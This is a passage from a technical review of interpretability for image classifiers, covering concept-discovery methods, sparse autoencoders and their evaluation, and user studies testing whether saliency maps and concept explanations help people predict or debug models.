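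The distance, however, compares activations, so it can differ from what people see. Adversarial examples show that two patches can have similar activations but look unrelated to a person, or look identical but have very different activations. Even when two throats look alike and have similar activations, the pair of patches, like a saliency map, doesn't show which property the network responded to. The displayed patch may also be smaller than the area the network used, because activations at one grid position usually depend on a much larger part of the photograph.

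## Concepts discovered inside a trained model

A prototype network picks its own example patches, but a designer has to build it that way from the start. TCAV works on an ordinary trained network, but it can only test concepts that a user thinks of. Nobody would have listed the missing letter tags that De Santis and colleagues' network had learned to rely on. Discovery methods instead look first for patterns that recur in the network's activations, and a person or a program then names them.

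### From labelled units to factorized activations

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) examines single units, each with its own feature map. It needs a collection of photographs in which people have outlined and labelled objects, parts, materials and colours. For each unit k, a program finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions in the whole collection. It stretches the feature map over each photograph x, marks the region M_k(x) above that level, and compares it with the region L_c(x) that people labelled as concept c:

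$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The unit gets the name of the concept with the highest overlap, provided the overlap is above 0.04. Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels, people labelled 3,000 pixels "dog", and 500 pixels are in both regions. The overlap is the 500 shared pixels divided by the 3,500 pixels in at least one region, or 0.14. If no other concept has a higher overlap, the unit counts as a dog detector, although half the pixels it marks aren't labelled "dog" and it misses five-sixths of the pixels that are.

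The concept names still come from a list that people wrote, and Ramaswamy and colleagues found that many of them change with the choice of labelled images. The method also assumes that a concept belongs to a single unit, but many units respond to several unrelated things.

ACE, from *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues, 2019), finds concepts without labelled regions. It cuts pictures of one class, such as "police van", into segments of several sizes, so that some show a wheel and others half the van. It enlarges each segment to the size of a full picture, fills the empty area with grey and records the network's activations. It groups segments with similar activations into clusters and discards clusters that come from only a few pictures. ACE uses the segments in each remaining cluster as the example pictures for a CAV, and ranks the clusters' importance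 by TCAV score. The user looks at the segments in a cluster and decides what they have in common.

A wheel on a grey background is unlike the network's training images, and *ConEx* warns that the edge between a segment and the background distorts the activations. Clustering also puts each segment in exactly one group, so a piece of red striped cloth can count as red or striped, but not both.

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023) lets concepts mix. It cuts square crops from pictures of a class and stacks their activations in a matrix A, one row per crop. A ReLU layer produces no negative numbers, so the program can look for two smaller matrices, also without negative numbers, whose product is close to A:

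$$A \approx UW$$

Each row of W is a concept's direction, and U contains the amount of each concept in each crop. For example, if the directions are (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1), a crop with activations (2, 3, 2) contains one unit of each concept, and a crop with (4, 0, 2) contains two units of the first and none of the second. To measure importance, CRAFT varies the amounts at random and calculates how much of the variation in the class's logit involves each concept. To show where a concept appears in an image, it makes a saliency map for the concept's amount instead of for a logit.

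The user therefore sees crops that suggest what the concept is and a heatmap of where it occurs in a new picture. This addresses the main complaint about saliency maps, that they mark a location without identifying the property that matters there. The heatmap is still a saliency map, though, so it needs the same tests as any other.

### Sparse autoencoders

Costa and Tolooshams (2026) note in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* that ACE and CRAFT can both be viewed as dictionary learning, which rewrites each list of activations as a weighted sum of directions from a fixed collection, the dictionary. ACE uses one direction per segment, and CRAFT allows any mixture with no negative weights. A sparse autoencoder uses a few directions from a dictionary that usually has many more directions than the layer has activations. It is based on superposition, the idea that a network can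 store more concepts than it has units by letting their directions overlap, as long as only a few concepts are present at a time.

The autoencoder is a small network with two steps. An encoder turns the activations a into a list of weights z, one for each dictionary direction, and a decoder adds up the directions with these weights:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

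The columns of W_dec are the dictionary. Training adjusts both steps to minimise

$$\|a - \hat a\|^2 + \lambda \sum_k |z_k|$$

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction of the activations. The second penalises large weights, which pushes most weights to zero. Some versions, called TopK, drop the penalty and keep only the K largest weights.

For example, a layer might have two activations and a dictionary of three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activations (3, 4) then equal three times the first direction plus four times the second, with a penalty of 7λ, or five times the third, with a penalty of 5λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favors the single direction because its penalty is lower. Whether these activations contain one concept or two therefore depends on the dictionary and the penalty as well as on the network being explained.

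A dictionary direction has no name at first. To name it, a researcher searches a large set of pictures for those where the direction has the highest weight. If they all show whales, the researcher calls the direction "whale". But these pictures are extreme cases, and pictures with a moderate weight may show something else.

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed a score for how well a direction's pictures belong together. It averages the similarity s_ij between pictures i and j, as measured by another image model, and gives more weight to pairs that activate the direction strongly:

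$$\mathrm{MS}_k = \frac{\sum_{i<j} z_k(x_i)\, z_k(x_j)\, s_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j} z_k(x_i)\, z_k(x_j)}$$

Suppose three pictures have weights of 1, 1 and 0.1. The first two have a similarity of 0.8, and each has a similarity of 0.2 to the third. The score is the average similarity, with each pair weighted by the product of its two pictures' weights. This gives 0.84/1.2, or 0.7, because the dissimilar picture has little weight. The directions of autoencoders trained on CLIP scored higher than CLIP's own units, and an experiment with people supported the score. Changing a direction's weight in CLIP also changed what a connected language model wrote about a picture. This is evidence that the direction affects the output, and top pictures alone can't provide such evidence.

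In the same year, Fel, Lubana and colleagues reported in *Archetypal SAE* that autoencoders trained in the same way on similar data can end up with very different dictionaries. A concept that appears in one autoencoder training run but not the next is hard to call part of the network, since the network itself hasn't changed. They address this by requiring each direction to be a weighted average of activations from real images, which keeps the dictionary close to the data and makes it more stable. But a stable method can still return the same wrong directions every time.

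### Comparing directions with human labels

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) checked discovered directions against concepts that people had labelled. They trained autoencoders with 128 to 4,096 directions on activations from CLIP and DINOv2. The pictures came from a bird collection with labelled attributes and from COCO, a set of everyday scenes with labelled objects.

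The matching score treats each direction as a yes-or-no detector that is active when its weight is above zero. Because a concept can be split among several directions, a program may combine up to three. Suppose pictures 1 to 4 of six show a striped belly, direction A is active on pictures 1 and 2, and direction B is active on pictures 3, 4 and 5. The F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are right with the share of striped bellies found, is 0.67 for A, 0.57 for B and 0.89 for "A or B". These combinations matched the labels better than single directions did for every type of autoencoder.

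A direction can match a label without representing the concept. For instance, a direction that responds to one species will match "striped belly" if that species has one. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image-editing model to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, such as a solid belly and a striped one on the same bird. They checked the edits with an attribute classifier and by hand. The directions matched to the new attribute should switch on, and those matched to the old one should switch off:

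$$\mathrm{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

Each Δ is the average change, over all pairs, in whether any of the matched directions is active. If the "striped" directions switch on in 60 of 100 pairs and off in 5, Δ_add is 0.55. If the "solid" ones switch off in 50 and on in 10, Δ_rem is −0.40, and the score is 0.95 out of a possible 2. The edits to the everyday scenes only removed an object, so the highest possible score for those scenes is 1.

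Both scores fell clearly when the researchers replaced the trained autoencoder with an untrained one or with random activations, and the edit-based score fell almost to zero. Pach and colleagues' score, averaged over all directions, hardly changed, possibly because pictures far along any direction tend to have similar activations and so look somewhat alike. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that this score was designed to judge single directions, not a whole autoencoder. Still, similarity among a direction's top pictures is weak evidence that training has found a concept.

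On the birds, TopK autoencoders matched the labels better as the dictionary grew to 2,048 directions, but their score on edited pictures peaked early and then dropped sharply. On the everyday scenes, most types of autoencoder also kept matching the labels better after their response to edits had begun to decline. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size. Every autoencoder also scored well below linear classifiers trained to detect each attribute, so the activations contained information about the attributes that the discovered directions didn't isolate.

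The test covers only labelled attributes. A direction for an unlabelled pattern doesn't count towards the score, even if the network relies on it, yet the purpose of discovering concepts was to find such patterns. The test also measures how directions respond to pictures, but not whether a classifier uses them to choose a class.

### Whether a description predicts the activations

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested directions without a fixed list of concepts. They cut each picture into a grid of 16 patches and had one model caption each patch. A language model read the patch captions and activations from five pictures that strongly activated a direction, and described what the direction seemed to respond to. It then used this description to predict the activations in ten other pictures, five with strong activations and five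 chosen at random. The direction's score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

The researchers trained 27 autoencoders, one for each combination of three types, three image models and three datasets.

| Type of autoencoder | Share of directions active | Variance reconstructed | Average description score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 50% | 93–99% | 0.15–0.35 |
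| TopK | 20% | 90–99% | 0.02–0.16 |
| Matching pursuit, which picks directions one at a time | 0.8% | 89–99% | 0.28–0.43 |

All of them reconstructed the activations well, but the descriptions predicted the activations moderately at best. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that the directions are concepts people can describe. The ReLU autoencoders were barely sparse, with half their directions active, so their results are weak evidence about autoencoders that use only a few.

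A low score could also come from the captions. Chiaburu and colleagues admit that captions discard visual information, and most of the resulting descriptions were generic. A direction that responds to a texture with no ordinary name would score low even if the network used it. Shuffling the captions reduced the average score in one setting from 0.35 to −0.01, so the method measures something real. In a survey, the language model's scores agreed fairly well with those of human participants (a correlation of 0.62), but the survey covered only two directions and 14 pictures, and the correlation's confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87.

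The description score didn't correlate with Pach and colleagues' score across the 27 autoencoders, although both are supposed to measure interpretability. Nor did either correlate strongly with measures of the dictionary's structure, such as the largest overlap between two of its directions. Costa and Tolooshams give a reason to distrust overlap on its own. They measure the interference between directions d_i and d_j as

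$$I_{ij} = (d_i \cdot d_j)\; \mathrm{E}[z_i z_j]$$

If two directions overlap heavily but are never active in the same picture, their interference is zero. A dictionary can therefore contain heavily overlapping directions without mixing up the concepts in any picture. Costa and Tolooshams tested their theory mainly on language models.

### Comparing directions with random ones

A random baseline shows how high a method can score without discovering any concepts. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) reports a score on which autoencoders do well. ImageNet's classes belong to WordNet, a tree of categories in which "killer whale" and "grey whale" are both kinds of whale. For each direction, the researchers listed the classes that activate it, found the smallest category containing them all, and calculated the share of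 that category's classes on the list. A direction that responds only to the two whales covers "whale" completely. If it also responded to one breed of dog, the smallest category would include more than 100 breeds, and coverage would fall below 3 per cent.

Of the 491,520 autoencoder directions across the 40 layers of DINOv2, 479 had coverage above 99 per cent, compared with 6 of the same number of random directions and none of the network's own units. In one late layer, 90 directions fully covered a category of several classes, such as sharks and rays, woodwind instruments or warships. The autoencoders clearly found structure that random directions miss. But only about one in a thousand of their directions had coverage above 99 per cent, so the result supports calling only those directions concepts.

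Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found less favourable results with stronger baselines. They began with artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real networks, four types of autoencoder each reconstructed about 71 per cent of the variance. But three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. The recovered directions were almost all among the most common.

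Real networks have no list of true directions, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with partly random ones. The randomization tests of saliency maps destroy the network being explained. Here the network stays intact, and the experimenter instead prevents part of the autoencoder from learning. These are the results for one type of autoencoder on the language model Gemma:

| Autoencoder | Variance reconstructed | Detecting a concept from one direction | Editing a fact |
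|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Dictionary kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random dictionary | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In the detection test, a language model described an autoencoder's directions and then used the descriptions to recognise text that activated them. It was right 90 per cent of the time for the fully trained autoencoder and 88 per cent of the time for the one kept near its random start. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The editing test changes one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, and checks that other facts stay the same.

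Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual scores aren't enough to show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful directions. With more than 70,000 directions, some will line up with almost any concept by chance. Their claim that the baselines match the fully trained version is somewhat generous to the baselines, because they use the best one for each score. The baseline kept near its random start comes closest on editing, and the random dictionary comes closest on detection. Across all their tests, the fully trained version was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on detection and 20 of 30 on editing.

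The strongest baseline is also less random than it sounds. Its directions must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points r, which still allows

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where u is any direction at right angles to r. Such a direction has a cosine of 0.6 with u, whereas two random directions in this layer typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The baseline therefore has room to learn a good deal. With the limit tightened to 0.95, the highest possible cosine with u is 0.31. The editing score then fell only to 0.68 and the detection score to 0.64, so the main criticism survives this objection.

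For image models, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and random autoencoders on four layers of CLIP, but only by visual inspection. Some trained directions had clearer themes in two of the layers, while many in the other two were ambiguous. The numbers from language models may not apply to image models, but a researcher who calls a direction a concept because of its score should show that a random baseline scores lower.

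### Putting concepts back into a saliency map

*ConEx* combines concepts with saliency maps and names every concept from the start. The language model GPT-4o lists visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill, and a segmentation program marks them in the class's pictures. The method keeps an attribute if it appears in at least 15 per cent of those pictures and the marked regions cover enough of the object. It then makes a CAV for each attribute from 100 segments that show it and 100 that show other attributes, which keeps the background out. These CAVs had an average cosine similarity of 0.68 with new segments of the same concept, compared with 0.59 for CAVs made from whole pictures.

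For a new picture, the CAV gives a map of where the network's activations resemble the concept. The method multiplies this map by importances from Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, so a region stays bright only if the concept is there and the region counts towards the class. To weight the concepts, it blanks out each one and measures the relative drop in the probability p of the class:

$$w = \frac{p - p_{\text{without}}}{p}$$

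If removing the yellow beak lowers the probability of "hornbill" from 0.9 to 0.45, the beak's weight is 0.5. The final map is the weighted sum of the concept maps. The method makes these maps only for convolutional networks, and for vision transformers it gives only global scores.

On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the *ConEx* maps scored 59.1 per cent on insertion and 8.5 on deletion. The closest competitor scored 58.0 and 9.5, and Grad-CAM scored 54.8 and 12.7. The comparison favours *ConEx* because its weights come from blanking out parts of the picture, which the deletion test also does. Its thresholds for keeping attributes were also the ones that gave the best insertion and deletion scores.

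FunnyBirds is a set of computer-generated birds. Software can draw the same bird without its beak or tail, so the test doesn't need damaged photographs. *ConEx* again scored highest, with 0.64 for correctness against 0.61 for the next best method. This score is ½ + ρ/2, where ρ is the rank correlation between a part's importance in the map and the effect of removing it, so 0.64 means a correlation of only 0.28. The concepts given to *ConEx* were also the same bird parts that the test removes.

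A user study with 58 participants tested whether people understand the concepts. Each participant saw a picture with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five sets of example pictures. The study compared *ConEx* with ACE and with MCD, another discovery method.

| Method | Correct matches | Concepts that participants found recognisable |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | 58% | 50% |
| MCD | 34% | 62% |
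| *ConEx* | 72% | 70% |

Participants could select up to three of the five candidates, so random guessing might score above the 20 per cent expected from a single choice. In a separate rating task, they gave the concept sets 8.3 out of 10 for clarity and 8.5 for how well they fitted the class. Since every *ConEx* concept began as a phrase about the class, people should find it easier to recognise than a cluster of activations. The study didn't test whether the concepts helped anyone predict the network's answers or find its mistakes.

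*ConEx* reports no test with randomized weights, although it uses Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which changes little under such tests. Its way of choosing concepts can also miss features the classifier relies on, which is the problem discovery methods were meant to solve. If a classifier recognises gazelles by the grass, GPT-4o might suggest "grass", but the filter favours regions on the animal and would probably reject it. The final map would then show understandable concepts such as horns and legs but omit the grass. ACE segments the whole image, including the background, so it could produce a cluster of grass segments without anyone first proposing grass as a concept.

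## What people can do with these explanations

Someone who recognises the horns and legs in a saliency map may still be unable to predict how the classifier would label a gazelle lying in snow. The *ConEx* user study, for example, tested only recognition.

Researchers can measure how well an explanation helps people understand a model by testing what they can do after seeing it. They might predict the model's output for a new picture, tell its right answers from its wrong ones, or find a flaw in it, such as reliance on a watermark. These abilities don't always go together. Someone who knows that a classifier calls every animal on snow a wolf can predict its answer for a picture of a husky on snow, but has to be able to tell a husky from a wolf to know that the answer is wrong. People can also like an explanation, or trust a model more because of it, without gaining any of these abilities.

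### Predicting the model's output

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) had people study pictures together with a classifier's answers and saliency maps. The participants then predicted the classifier's answers for new pictures without the maps. Showing maps at this stage could have given away the answers. For example, a "map" that just printed the predicted label would let anyone predict perfectly without learning anything about the classifier.

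The score after K training pictures compares people who trained with maps to people who trained on the same pictures without them:

$$\text{Utility}_K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}$$

Here f(x) is the classifier's answer, and ψ^(K)(x) and ψ^(0)(x) are the predictions of people who trained with and without maps. A score of 1 means the maps made no difference. In one task, people were right 77.6 per cent of the time after their first session with Grad-CAM and 55.7 per cent without maps, so the score was 1.39. The overall utility combines the scores from three sessions, each with five training pictures and seven test pictures.

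Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online. After screening, they analysed results from about 240 people for each of three tasks, or 30 per condition. As a control, one group saw heatmaps made from the picture without the classifier, because any heatmap might make people pay more attention.

In the first task, a classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by whether the background was snow or grass. Half of its answers on the study's pictures were wrong, so identifying the animal correctly didn't help people predict its answers. The leaf task used two plant families that people can't easily tell apart by shape. The fox task used pictures of kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet, and half of the answers were again wrong.

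| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap made without the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion (covering parts of the picture) | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

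Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with the huskies and wolves. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped significantly with the leaves. No method helped with the foxes. Grad-CAM's coarse blobs may be enough to show that a classifier uses the snow, while the veins and edges of a leaf need a finer map. The leaf scores also had less room to rise, because people without maps were already right 78.6 per cent of the time in the last session. Even perfect predictions would have scored only 1.27.

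### Why a faithful map may not help

Colin and colleagues tested whether the maps failed on the foxes because they weren't faithful enough. The fox maps did no worse than the others on the deletion score, the study's measure of faithfulness. Across the tasks where maps helped, the relation between faithfulness and usefulness was weak and possibly negative, and some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful.

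A faithful map can fail to help people because they can't read it. The deletion score is also an imperfect measure of faithfulness, since it depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. The result is a good reason not to choose a map for human use by its deletion score. It is weaker evidence that faithfulness doesn't matter, because people can hardly learn a classifier's rule from a map that misrepresents it.

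The researchers also considered whether the maps were too complicated, measuring complexity by how well each map compressed as an image file. Simpler maps were more useful for the huskies and wolves, but the result was inconclusive for the leaves. The fox maps were no more complicated than the rest.

The explanation that fitted best was that saliency maps show which parts of an image influenced the classifier, but not which features of those parts mattered. Colin and colleagues compared the regions each method highlighted in the two classes, using an automatic measure that approximates human judgements of visual similarity. The more alike the regions looked, the less useful the maps were, and for the foxes the regions looked very alike with every method.

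This supports the argument that people need to know the property as well as the place. But much of the correlation could come from differences between the three tasks, which also varied in the network used and in how familiar the pictures were. With only three tasks, these influences are hard to separate.

### Giving people concepts instead

If the missing property is the problem, concept-based explanations should help. *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of test with 465 participants to compare three concept methods: ACE, CRAFT and its own.

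The method starts from the last hidden layer, where each activation, multiplied by its weight, adds a known amount to the logit. It adds up these amounts, largest first, until the predicted class scores highest. This usually takes few activations, with a median of one for a ResNet-50 and three for a vision transformer. The method then blurs parts of the picture until each of these activations falls below a threshold, and shows the user the region whose blurring had this effect.

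People predicted the classifier's output significantly better with this method than with ACE or CRAFT when the classes were huskies and wolves or otters and beavers. But ACE was only about as useful as no explanation on those two tasks, with utilities of 1.01 and 0.96. On kit foxes and red foxes, none of the concept methods beat having no explanation. People were right 76 to 83 per cent of the time with ACE, compared with 84 to 89 per cent without explanations.

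The fox results don't settle whether concepts work better than heatmaps. Without explanations, people were right only 59 to 62 per cent of the time in Colin and colleagues' fox task, but in Geng and colleagues' version they already did well enough to leave little room for improvement. The two tasks can't have been equally difficult, so comparing their scores would be misleading. Colin and colleagues also cite a study with artificial pictures, in which people were no better at finding the features that biased a model with concept-based explanations than with none.

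### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 online workers to judge whether a classifier's answers were right. Everyone saw the photograph, the predicted label, some examples of that class and the classifier's confidence. One group saw nothing else. Two groups also saw saliency maps, one group from Grad-CAM and the other from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that keep the class's score highest. A fourth group saw a heatmap of the most noticeable object, made by a program that didn't use the classifier. The last group saw the three training pictures of the predicted class whose activations were closest to the photograph's.

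The classifier was right on a third of the photographs and wrong on another third. The rest were adversarial images, which it also got wrong.

| Additional explanation | Correct judgements, ImageNet | Correct judgements, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Most noticeable object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

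Grad-CAM made almost no difference. The nearest pictures were significantly better than Grad-CAM on ImageNet, but on dog breeds both the nearest pictures and Extremal Perturbation did significant harm.

The dog results depend heavily on the mix of photographs. Two-thirds of the classifier's answers were wrong, so a person who rejected every answer would have been right about 67 per cent of the time, more often than any of the groups was. Nguyen and colleagues found that explanations tended to make people accept answers, which leads to more mistakes when most answers are wrong.

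They also estimated how people would do on ordinary photographs, with no adversarial images and the classifier right as often as usual. On dogs, people shown the nearest pictures now did best, with 82.9 per cent correct, slightly above the 81.1 per cent for an automatic rule that accepts only confident answers. On ImageNet, heatmap users reached up to 88.8 per cent, against 84.8 per cent for people who saw only the confidence and 80.8 per cent for the automatic rule. But people shown the heatmap that ignored the classifier also beat the rule by about 6 points or more, so people may have benefited without learning anything about the classifier.

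The nearest pictures could also be enough for a viewer to reject a wrong answer without knowing why the classifier gave it. When the classifier mistook another bird for a lorikeet, the nearest pictures showed the lorikeet's blue and orange pattern, which the bird in the photograph lacked.

Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether maps help people more when they fall on the object. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, three scores of how well the map matched the object had correlations of 0.15 to 0.22 with the accuracy of people's judgements. In the other cases, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. The study guaranteed only two viewers for each combination of photograph and explanation, so the accuracy for a single photograph was a rough estimate, which would weaken any correlation. But the results don't support using these scores in place of a test with people.

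### Believing wrong predictions

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared heatmaps with prototype networks in 19 studies with 50 online workers each, 950 in total. (The first author is not the Kim who developed TCAV.) The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM and from BagNet, a classifier that adds up evidence from small patches. The prototype networks were ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which places its prototypes at the branches of a decision tree.

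In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether it was right. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible classes and picked the correct one, so guessing would give 25 per cent. The researchers hid the names of the classes to make people rely on the explanations. These are the results for photographs of birds:

| Explanation | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct class picked, when the model was right |
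|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every explanation method. They believed correct predictions more often than wrong ones by 5 percentage points with Grad-CAM and 20 with ProtoPNet. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias and conclude that explanations create trust even in wrong predictions.

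However, the study had no group without explanations. Kim and colleagues left it out because, with the class names hidden, such a group would have had no relevant information. But it would have shown how often people answer "correct" by default. The results show that explanations failed to warn people about wrong predictions, but without that baseline they can't show that explanations raised trust.

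In the four-way task, when the model was wrong, people with Grad-CAM maps found the correct class only 26.4 per cent of the time, about as often as by guessing, but they identified the class the model had chosen 53.6 per cent of the time. The maps helped them identify the model's answer but not recognise that it was wrong. Predicting the model's answer was an easier task here than in Colin and colleagues' study, because participants could look at the maps while they answered.

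People also valued explanations more than their results justified. For low-risk uses, they would choose a model without explanations only if it was 6.2 points more accurate than one with them. For high-risk uses such as self-driving cars, it had to be 10.9 points more accurate. After people learned their results, their average rating of their own understanding fell from 3.8 to 3.5, where 3 means fair and 4 means good.

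### A dispute over prototypes

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, object to how HIVE tested prototype networks. Participants rated similarity on a graded scale, which different people may interpret differently. HIVE grouped the prototypes by class and hid how strongly each was activated, although the network uses those strengths to classify the image. It also marked prototypes with rectangles, which can cover much more of the image than the area the network responded to.

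In one test, participants saw the ten most strongly activated prototypes for a photograph, each with its relative strength and a number for its class, and guessed which class the network had predicted. They were right 96.0 per cent of the time for ProtoPNet and 92.9 per cent for TesNet, a related design, but only 48.8 per cent for ProtoPool, whose prototypes each belong to several classes.

The scores were high because people could guess the answer from the class numbers without looking at the pictures. If seven of the ten prototypes have the class number 14, anyone can guess 14. The test shows that people can follow the last step of the calculation, but not that they understand why the prototypes matched. It also used only photographs for which the ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the network's answer, which was true of just 12 per cent of ProtoPool's decisions on the bird collection.

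Davoodi and colleagues tested the matches separately. For ProtoPNet, participants judged the prototype and the matching region of the photograph to be similar only 40.4 per cent of the time, and no method exceeded 43.0 per cent. Kim and colleagues similarly found a correlation of only 0.06 between ProtoTree's similarity scores and people's ratings. So changing the questions made the networks' decisions look much easier to follow, but people still often couldn't see the similarity that is supposed to explain them.

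A prototype network can classify an image correctly even when the image looks little like the prototype it matches. If a redstart's activations are at a distance of 5 from the redstart prototype and 6 from every other prototype, the network will answer "redstart". Davoodi and colleagues saw this in a TesNet with only one prototype for each of seven animal classes. It was about 88 per cent accurate, although its prototypes looked very little like the regions they matched.

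### Finding a flaw

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and saliency maps, and rated whether they would recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The maps came from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients.

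People gave a sound model median ratings of 4, 4 and 3 with the three kinds of map, and gave a model trained on partly wrong labels 1, 2 and 1. They also rejected a model whose top layer the researchers had randomized, and one that had to classify breeds absent from its training data. But in all three cases they mostly cited the model's wrong breed labels, which they could spot themselves, rather than the maps.

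The maps mattered more for a model that had learned to rely on the background. That model got median ratings of 2, 2 and 3, and most people said the map didn't highlight the part of the picture they expected, though some still recommended the model. No group worked without maps, so the study can't show how much the maps contributed.

In their later study with 200 people, Adebayo and colleagues added such a group and compared SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores and a list of the training pictures that most influenced a prediction. They told half of the participants about possible false cues in the training data. The participants again rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog classifier, and these were the medians:

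| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the flawed model. Without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV users rated it one point below the sound model, so the explanations may have raised some doubt, but not enough to make them reject it. The TCAV users' advantage is also only one point, and the medians are noisy. People who had a warning but no explanation rated the flawed model higher than the sound one.

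Adebayo and colleagues also tested the methods without human participants. They trained networks on X-rays and dog photographs to rely on one of three cues: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. Adding the cue to a picture made each of these networks switch to the associated class more than 85 per cent of the time. Saliency maps and TCAV could both reveal the tag and the stripes to someone who tested for them. TCAV had trouble detecting the blur even when the researchers tested for it directly, and saliency maps were also unreliable for it. The maps also tended to mark the tag in networks that ignored it, though TCAV raised this false alarm less often.

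A developer who doesn't know about the tag faces a harder problem. A saliency map can't highlight a tag if the X-ray doesn't have one, and TCAV tests only the concepts the developer thinks of. For the ordinary medical concepts, Adebayo and colleagues found no significant difference between the TCAV scores of sound and flawed networks, so those scores would not have prompted a developer to look for a tag.

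*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) describes a study in which people try to repair a model by marking concepts it shouldn't use. The instructions explain that a classifier may recognise wolves by the snow behind them. Participants look through image patches from one model and named concepts from another, a post-hoc concept bottleneck model. The researchers had added some possibly misleading concepts to the second model's list. Like the people Adebayo and colleagues warned, these participants know what kind of problem to look for, but they also see some of the possibly misleading concepts listed by name. The design can test whether people remove a bad concept when they see it, but not whether they would discover one that nobody had listed.

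### Heatmaps against concepts, and lay people against experts

Of these experiments, only the one with 200 dog-classifier testers gave heatmaps and concept scores to people doing the same task. The caption experiment gave people only saliency maps, and Schrouff and colleagues gave them only concept scores, so those results can't be used to compare the two.

Some recent user studies measure something else. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 participants looked at a heatmap and the matching part of a photograph, then chose the object from a list. A map that neatly outlines the object will do well on this task even if the classifier didn't use the object. *FaCT* (2025) combines the two kinds of explanation by showing each concept as ten pictures, with or without a heatmap of where the concept is. Its 38 respondents rated how interpretable the concepts were, which measures their opinion of the explanation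 rather than what they could do with it.

Most participants in the larger studies were online workers with little knowledge of machine learning. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their ImageNet task with 11 machine-learning researchers. The six who saw the nearest training pictures were right 76.7 per cent of the time, and the five who saw Grad-CAM maps were right 68.0 per cent of the time. This ranking was the same as for lay people, but 11 participants are too few to establish much more than that.

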